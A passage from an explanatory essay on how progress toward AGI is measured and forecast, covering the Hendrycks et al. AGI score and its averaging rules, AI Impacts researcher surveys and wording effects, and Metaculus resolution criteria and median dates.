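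Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10 percent of the total score. They divided each ability into parts and graded the models on sample tasks. To test long-term memory storage, for example, a person might ask the model about a film they watched together last weekend. The table gives the scores out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
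|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding hidden rules, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sounds, images, video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | made-up facts, some fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning, some perception and generation |
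| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | rhythm, music, speech sounds, some voice quality |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The test consists of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so it is hard for a company to train a model on the answers. But people grade the systems by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different estimates, so a bet on a particular score would have to name the grader.

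The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and plenty of university graduates couldn't answer both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including the AGI score, lack robust comparisons with human performance. GPT-5 is 43 points short of 100, but if a typical graduate scored 85, it would be 28 points behind that graduate.

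### What one zero does

GPT-5's ten scores average 57 percent, but the model scored 0 for long-term memory storage. The minimum is therefore 0, and so is the *geometric mean*, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

Suppose GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 10 for storage. The *harmonic mean* in the table is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low scores pull it down even more than they pull down the geometric mean.

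| Rule for combining the scores | GPT-5 as scored | With one point for storage |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% |
| Minimum | 0% | 10% |

The same small improvement adds 1 percentage point under one rule and 49 under the geometric mean. The geometric mean would have shown no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and this improvement would then cover nearly half the distance to AGI.

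All four rules belong to one family, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses to build an alternative score. For *n* abilities with scores *s*, the *generalised mean* is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The lower *p* is, the less a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. With one point for storage instead of zero, GPT-5 would get about 48 percent, so this score is also very sensitive to the zero.

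Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5, not 0, because the calculation replaces each zero score with one millionth of the human level to keep the formula from breaking down. Using one thousandth instead would give about 31 percent, and one billionth about 8 percent. Nobody can measure the difference between a thousandth and a billionth of human memory, so the 16 percent is arbitrary. Fourati's calculations also start from an average of 58 percent, one point above the published total.

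The argument for a strict rule is that abilities depend on one another. A person who can't form new memories will struggle at nearly any job, however good they are at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this point. They describe a hypothetical AI that scores 90 percent overall but 0 for memory storage as having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

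But multiplying the scores is too strict. A deaf mathematician who scored 0 for auditory processing would have a geometric mean of 0 however well she did on the other nine abilities, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on how many tasks require the missing ability, and that can't be calculated from the scores alone.

Scores under the strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and memory retrieval separately, while Burnell and colleagues have a single faculty for memory. If we merge storage and retrieval in GPT-5's results, it has nine abilities and scores 2 out of 10 for long-term memory. Its average then rises from 57 to 61 percent, and its geometric mean rises from 0 to 54 percent. Dividing abilities more finely lowers the scores. When Fourati takes geometric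 means of the parts within each ability, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70 percent to 19 or 5 percent, depending on the weights, and its visual and auditory scores drop almost to 0.

As outside evidence for the 24 percent, Fourati cites the similar scores of two versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2 (about 18 and 10 percent). This support is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability measure different things, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since passed 95 percent.

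The choice of averaging rule affects how far away AGI appears to be, but not when it counts as reached. Hendrycks and colleagues give no extra credit for performance above the human standard, so an average of 100 percent requires a score of 100 on every ability, and then every other mean is 100 too.

An AGI score of 100 percent requires a system to pass every test, so the date of reaching it depends on whichever test is passed last. One of the hundred points is for moving a pointer quickly, for example by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. A system that could do everything else would score 99 and would not count as AGI. A threshold of 95 percent would avoid this, but then a system could qualify with only half marks for memory storage, and the choice of rule would matter again.

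### Do human categories fit machines?

Factor analysis identified the ten abilities from differences in people's test scores. It can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, however much people rely on it. Abilities that go together in people also may not go together in machines. Someone who can analyse a long novel can normally recount the plot the next day, but GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and zero for remembering new information later.

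This affects what a test result means, because psychologists know a good deal about what else a person who scores well on a memory test can do, but much less about what a machine with the same score can do. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers would need to check whether human psychological tests suit computers before using them. Burnell and colleagues, who also borrow from psychology, accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have abilities with no human counterpart. Language models, for instance, receive text directly without having to see it.

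Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. A checklist of what educated people can do is a reasonable place to start if the question is whether a machine can do the same, even if the machine's abilities are organised quite differently. This answers the objection to the items on the list, but it does less to justify the number of categories or the weight of each, because those come from how people differ from one another.

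The categories also overlap, so one weakness can lower several scores. GPT-5 lost 43 points, 16 of them for seeing, hearing, or holding sights and sounds in mind. Those 16 were spread over three abilities, and some of the seven points it lost for speed were also on tasks that involve images or sound. A single improvement in how a model handles images and sound could therefore raise four scores.

Another dispute is whether workarounds should count. A model with a very long context window, the text it can take into account at once, can take in a whole project without needing to store anything. A model that makes things up can search the web instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions", because they hide a weakness without fixing it, and doubt that long contexts will be enough for work that takes weeks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including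 its built-in tools, and care about how well it keeps track of information, whatever method it uses. They admit that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. A model that saves notes to a file could easily recall yesterday's grocery list, one of the sample tasks for storage. Whether that earns points depends on the grader's view, and under a strict rule those few points could change the total by tens of percentage points.

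### Are equal weights fair?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and call this one of many possible choices. GPT-5's ability scores range from 0 to 100 percent, so in principle the choice of weights could give it any overall score in that range. Moderate changes to the weights have moderate effects. If memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51 percent. If reading and writing counted for 20 percent and mathematics for another 20, with the rest again shared equally, it would score 68 percent.

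Giving each ability equal weight also makes the score depend on how the list divides them. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30 percent of the total and mathematics 10 percent. Within the abilities, speech recognition is worth four points, deduction two and planning one. An employer might choose those proportions when hiring a court stenographer but probably wouldn't when hiring a project manager.

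Equal weights are a reasonable default for describing a system, because any other weights would need a purpose to justify them, and "general" intelligence isn't supposed to serve any one purpose. Someone forecasting when AI will affect a particular kind of work should instead weight each ability by how much that work requires it. Hendrycks and colleagues use separate terms for an AI that makes human labor obsolete and for one that can run AI research by itself.

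### Is 57 percent more than halfway?

How far away AGI looks on this score depends on the kind of average used. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months, and a straight line through the two results reaches 100 in early 2029. Under the geometric mean, both models score 0, so the same extrapolation gives no date.

Even with the average, the line assumes that the remaining points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones. All 30 points came from seven of the ten abilities. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve, and if they never did, the total would stop at 77. But a single method for letting models learn continually might gain most of the ten points for storage within months. The test adds up marks for tasks without measuring how much time, money or research each mark will take, so a score of 57 percent can't mean 57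 percent of the time, money or research needed to reach 100.

In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other single-number measures can't replace the missing scores for newer models. On a capability index from Epoch AI, a research group, GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, but these figures aren't percentages of human ability.

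GPT-6 Astra's abilities still appear uneven. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that it scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6 percent on operating a computer, 59.3 percent on complex professional tasks and 41.4 percent on office workflows. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so Astra's result there would not raise its AGI score above GPT-5's. On memory, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Astra invents useful notations while it works but then discards them, so it can't build on them in later tasks. If so, it may still score poorly for memory storage. Only running the tests would show whether that score is 0 or 3, and this difference matters most under the geometric mean.

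Hendrycks and colleagues made one forecast with their scale, saying in October 2025 that a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. Checking this requires scores for the best models from the following twelve months, and their website had none in August 2026.

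## Surveys of AI researchers: tasks versus occupations

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at everything. The combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for researchers asked about tasks and in 2116 for those asked about occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, even though a job is mostly a bundle of tasks and the two should be close. The difference between researchers who had studied in Asia and everyone else was much smaller, with the first group expecting machines to do every task 11 years earlier.

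*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the year before the survey. The team wrote to everyone they could reach, offered $50 to take part, and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views. They got 2,778 replies, 15 percent of those they contacted. The answers are now three years old, so the predicted dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect today. But the answers are still good evidence of how much wording matters, because the team assigned the questions at random.

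### Two definitions of "everything"

*High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is reached when machines, without human help, could do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than human workers. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

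The cost condition makes both definitions demanding. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on most levels of ARC's games but cost about 27 times as much, so it would not have met that condition on this task.

The 2023 forecasts combine 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. Grace and her colleagues also asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
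|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023 the two forecasts reached a 10 percent chance only ten years apart. The two questions therefore produce similar answers about whether full automation might come soon, but different dates for a 50 percent chance.

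Between 2022 and 2023, the 50 percent date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. The two shifts were similar in proportion, each cutting the expected wait by about a third. Over the same period, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year.

Logically, FAOL shouldn't come after HLMI. HLMI requires a machine that can do every task, and such a machine could do every job that consists of tasks. That includes jobs like nursing, where the worker also has to decide which task to do next, because making that decision is a task too.

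### From thousands of answers to one date

Each researcher gave three points, for example a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent.

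A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) shows that one respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers reaches 99.98 percent by then. But when he used curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

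The choice of what to average matters more. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities gives a mean wait of about 784,000 years for a 50 percent chance of FAOL, because a few respondents answered "never", which Grace and colleagues coded as 100 million years. Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem but can hide disagreement. If three researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2100 at 5, 10 and 90 percent, the average is 35 percent, a figure none of them gave, and the median is 10 percent.

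Adamczewski found that the actual answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100 form two big clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent. The 50 percent chance in 2116 therefore probably reflects disagreement among researchers, rather than a typical researcher who thinks the odds are even.

Adamczewski prefers to take medians and to pool the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has very little confidence that medians are better than averages. His reason for pooling is practical. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and the seventh gave both.

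A single number would make that kind of selection harder, but 2073 is not a forecast of any event the respondents considered. It makes sense as an estimate only if HLMI and FAOL are two names for the same event. A reader who thinks they differ would do better with both dates and both definitions.

### Why would jobs take longer than tasks?

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but their preprint suggests several possible reasons. One is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars and other catastrophes. That allowance would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. When Adamczewski recalculated the forecasts by the original method, HLMI had an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2110 and FAOL a 50 percent chance. If disruption were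 the only difference, researchers would have to see a 37.5 percent chance (1 − 50/80) that it would delay automation past 2110. The same calculation for 2051 gives more than 60 percent.

The questions about occupations also made people think of particular jobs. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

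This can't be the whole explanation, because researchers gave very late dates even for a single job, their own. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the 2016 answers by where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in North America gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 74 years, and an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher within about 124. For those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years.

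Respondents didn't expect physical work to take longest to automate. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, compared with 24 years for every task. When they named the jobs that would be automated last, the largest group of answers was computer and mathematical work, ahead of science, healthcare, management and the arts. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", but that may not explain why their forecasts for the two differ.

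Some respondents may also have read "automatable" as "automated", despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their RAND report, where they state that FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, the opposite of what respondents were told. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and human researchers checked it. But adoption would have to be very slow to explain the whole gap between 2047 and 2116. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity, and a lag that long after 2047 would end between 2067 and 2087, at least 29 years before 2116.

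The journal version of the paper, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, no longer mentions physical work or adoption. It adds a simpler possibility, that people don't think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. This fits the evidence best. People may read "task" as something short with a clear result, like a test question, whereas they read "surgeon" as everything a surgeon does in a career.

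If so, many respondents didn't take "every task" literally. The 2023 answers also suggest this, because researchers expected to wait 24 years for machines that could do every task, but 27 years for a machine that could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Solving such problems is part of mathematicians' work, so machines that can do every task should be able to do it too. Repeating the survey and changing one feature of the questions at a time could show which explanation is right.

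### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers' answers also depended on whether they were asked for years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. They gave the other half three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely the event was within each.

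In the survey, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50 percent after 17 years among respondents who were asked for years, and after 34 years among those who were asked for probabilities. A person with a settled opinion would give equivalent answers to both versions of the question. If she thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, she will answer "20 years" to one and "50 percent" to the other. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally, because nobody knows which version produces better forecasts.

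Adamczewski lists the median answers before any fitting or averaging:

| | Wait for a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 70 years | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

The longest periods differ because of a mistake in an early version of the survey. Grace and colleagues kept the difference so they could compare results across years.

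Together, the two effects of wording can make AI researchers seem to hold opposing views, either of which a newspaper could report as what the field thinks. The median researcher gave an even chance by 2043 when the question was about tasks and asked for a year, but a 10 percent chance by 2073 when it was about occupations and asked for a probability.

Other respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered while they had worked in it. They didn't have to forecast human-level AI, but extending their estimates at a constant rate gives human-level performance in that area after a median of 19 years. This is far closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL, though an area of AI is much narrower than all human tasks.

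These effects may mean that researchers disagree less than their answers suggest, because part of the spread comes from the questions. Adamczewski mentions a harsher interpretation, that expert opinion on the matter is unstable or even undefined. The two versions of the HLMI question describe the same event, so a better definition could not have removed the difference between 17 and 34 years. A clear definition of the event doesn't ensure that respondents have an opinion on it.

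### Most, 90 percent or all

Other surveys have used easier targets. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Grace and colleagues based their 2016 definition on this one but deliberately made it stricter, and noted that an easier target should produce earlier dates. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked when machines would together do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

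Suppose there are only ten tasks, which become feasible for machines in 2024, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2060. Machines can do most of them once they can do six, in 2030. They can do 90 percent in 2040 and every task in 2060. Nobody in this example disagrees about technology, and the date still moves by 30 years. (Zhang and colleagues require *more* than 90 percent, which with only ten tasks would mean all ten.)

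Now suppose that these tasks make up five jobs, each combining an easy task with a hard one: 2024 with 2060, 2025 with 2040, 2026 with 2035, 2027 with 2032, and 2028 with 2030. In 2030 machines can do six of the ten tasks but only one of the five jobs, because a job can't be automated until machines can do both of its tasks. They can do most jobs in 2035, five years after they can do most tasks. But they can do every task and every job in the same year, 2060. A gap between the dates for tasks and jobs is therefore reasonable if the definition requires machines to do most of them, but not if it requires machines to do all of them.

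| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Reference human | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | most professions | typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | every task, more cheaply | human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | every occupation, more cheaply | human workers | 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | median person paid to do the task | 2060 |

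The definition that is easiest to meet has the earliest date, as expected, but the choice of experts explains part of that. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI, and their median date was 2040. The median was 2050 among the hundred most cited AI authors, 29 of whom replied. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they should have explained "most", which could refer to most professions or to the professions in which most people work. One expert told them he or she could not say what a typical human was.

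Lowering the standard from every task to 90 percent of tasks had no visible effect on the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by their own method and got 2058 for every task, while their own 2019 respondents gave 2060 for the easier target. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress between the two surveys, which would have hidden the effect. When 49 people from the 2016 survey answered the original question again, their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in so small a group this could be chance. Or respondents may have paid little attention to the last 10 percent of tasks, although those tasks can determine the date.

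Polls from before 2012, several of which Müller and Bostrom collected, used even more varied targets. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, participants predicted when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41 percent were "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent were "never". In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference gave machines an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. The target in Michie's 1972 poll was just "adult human level".

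### The forecasts against events

Some of the 2023 survey's milestones are precise enough to check. Researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, by 2045, and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, by 2050.

Both milestones had been reached by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem in analysis that dates from 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). In November, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It is debatable whether that proof counts, because the survey's wording requires the machine to work without further human input. The invariant subspace problem, also famous and open for decades,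 is a clearer case. A model at Anthropic found the counterexample that settled it, and people then checked the argument (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

An event that happens after three years doesn't refute a forecast of a 50 percent chance within 27, because the forecast includes some chance that it happens early. But that chance was probably small. The survey's forecast for HLMI reached 10 percent after four years and 50 percent after 24. If the forecast for open problems rose in a similar way, researchers put the chance of the event happening within three years below 10 percent.

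Forecasts of other kinds of progress have also been too slow. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other subjects) made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

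A forecast about programming failed even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 33 percent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from one calendar quarter, although later sets may be harder.

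Researchers' forecasts have sometimes moved later instead. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across their surveys.

The forecasting errors seen since 2023 are good reason to suspect that 2047 was too late for HLMI, but we can't use them to calculate a corrected date. HLMI requires AI to wire a house as well as do mathematics, and its success in mathematics is weak evidence about wiring. That success is even weaker evidence about the 2116 forecast for occupations, because nobody knows how much of that date came from respondents' beliefs about machines and how much from the word "occupation" in the question.

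According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group repeated the survey in 2024 with almost identical questions, and the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent opinions, collected in April and May 2026 from the LEAP panel of experts and skilled forecasters.

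## Forecasting questions with fixed criteria: Metaculus and LEAP

A survey can let each respondent decide what "every task" means because nobody scores the answers. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public events, award users points for accuracy. Each Metaculus question therefore needs *resolution criteria*, the written conditions under which Metaculus will judge that the event has happened. The criteria replace a vague event, such as the arrival of general AI, with a list of things that somebody can check.

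EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. But researchers can only score forecasts on questions that have resolved, and Metaculus's two long-running questions about general AI, both from 2020, were still open in late 2026.

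### Eight tasks

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. To count as weakly general, a system has to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, which was for text-only conversation.
- Score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to. In "The mug didn't fit under the tap because it was too tall", "it" is the mug. Change "tall" to "low" and "it" becomes the tap.
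- Match the 75th percentile of human candidates on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system has to read images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, chose four harder tasks that August. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the wording as it stood in March 2026:

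- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine.
- Control a suitable robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- Average at least 90 percent on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. (Older copies of the criteria also require at least 75 percent in every subject, a much stricter aggregation rule.)
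- Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.

Both questions require a single unified system, which should be able to explain its answer to an exam problem, for example, or report on its progress while it plays or builds. This requirement is much of what makes the questions a test of generality, because without it a company could pass by bundling four specialised programs. The tasks are samples of what a general system could do. They were a sensible choice in 2020 because they had so little in common that a single system able to do them all could probably do much else.

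Still, neither list limits cost or requires the system to learn a job over several months. In a very small market on the prediction site Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that Barnett's criteria are too easy at 76 percent. The market's creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop truly new capabilities for itself might meet them.

### A date that slid

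The table gives the Metaculus community's median dates. The brackets show the middle half of the forecast distribution, where copies of the site record it.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 (November 2025 to December 2029) | – |
| September 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to May 2030) | – |
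| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| About November 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | – |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was once earlier than any date in the table. It was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the median moved later by more than 16 months. The expected wait grew from about 19 months to about 24, even though models improved very quickly during that year.

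A forecast date can recede without forecasters becoming more pessimistic about AI. Suppose there is a 2.8 percent chance each month that somebody publishes a qualifying demonstration. The median wait is then two years however long the question has been open, so the median date moves back as time passes. This is a natural way to forecast an event that depends on someone getting round to it.

Metaculus's forecast date for general AI was 4 April 2030 in February 2025, moved as late as October 2033, and was back to 15 April 2030 in early December 2026. The distribution has a long tail of late dates. In late October 2026, its upper quartile was six years after the median and its lower quartile less than three years before it. This tail matters when comparing platforms. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Barnett's criteria and displays an "expected" year of 2036,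 but that is a mean, which such a tail makes later than the median.

### Why weakly general AI has not arrived

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of Aguirre's four criteria as met, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

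Those are three different models, and the question requires a single one. A newer model could presumably do all three tasks, but a strict judge would still object. In the experiment that GPT-4.5 passed, students and online recruits mostly made small talk for five minutes, whereas Metaculus's administrators interpret the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. GPT-3 scored just under 90 percent on the original Winograd schemas.

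The Loebner Prize is a further obstacle. The last contest took place in 2019, a few months before Aguirre's question opened, and nobody ever won the silver award. Anyone can still run a test of that type, but no organisers remain to decide whether it qualifies. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* also casts doubt on whether the contest measured intelligence, since simulated typing errors may have done more to help programs fool the judges.

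The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data was a reasonable way to exclude memorised answers. But leading models are trained on a large part of the internet, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so the limit could disqualify nearly all of them, including those that can prove new theorems.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is the requirement most often blamed for the question remaining open. The player has to climb past a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, so a program that learns by trial and error has very little to learn from. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question resolved "in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and of Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games. That date is too early, because GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games, Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation, and the clause requiring a unified system is meant to rule out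 combining two such programs.

The case is much better for 2026, when GPT-6 Astra played ARC's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. But those games advance only when the player moves, while *Montezuma's Revenge* runs continuously. The same essay found that Operator, an early computer-using agent from OpenAI, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The question may therefore be open because no current model can explore the 24 rooms, or because nobody has published a proper attempt, since AI companies have little to gain from showing that their models can play a game from 1984.

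Metaculus (2023) also accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria, so a company could settle the question without having its system take the tests. If people dispute the statement, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day the system and its capabilities first became public, which may be long before the vote. That rule may explain why the late October Metaculus forecast gave a 25 percent chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had passed about a month earlier. Some forecasters apparently thought that a qualifying system might already exist, although others may not have updated an old forecast.

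Metaculus has two other ways to close a question. According to its FAQ, which Longterm Wiki also preserves, a question can be resolved as "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear or "annulled" if the question itself is flawed. Either would end the wait but leave some 1,800 forecasters without a score.

### The model Ferrari

Barnett's exam criterion is no longer an obstacle, since leading models' average score passed 90 percent in 2024. Current models would probably do well on APPS too, but a recent score may be hard to find because companies have moved on to harder programming tests. The other two tasks would take more effort to stage. The Turing test has to last two hours, while the longest conversations in the tests described earlier lasted fifteen minutes, and assembling the model car requires a robot with very dexterous hands.

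Robots have improved quickly. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Anthropic tested whether its general-purpose models could operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks by itself, and people working with it took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes, failing the one that involved repositioning a ball. Building a detailed model car requires that kind of careful handling, so that criterion is probably still an obstacle.

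Whether the robotics requirement should delay the arrival of general intelligence depends on whether the definition includes physical skills. AI could meet every milestone that matters to someone interested in office work while Barnett's question stays open because no robot has met the requirement. But one demonstration is enough, so an enthusiast with the right hardware could satisfy it in an afternoon.

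Some Metaculus users were probably forecasting what the headline suggested to them, rather than the tasks listed underneath, such as building the toy car. In late October 2026, the median forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't add exactly, and far fewer people had answered the question about superintelligence, but a superintelligent AI should be able to tell a robot how to build a toy car.

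### LEAP asks a panel

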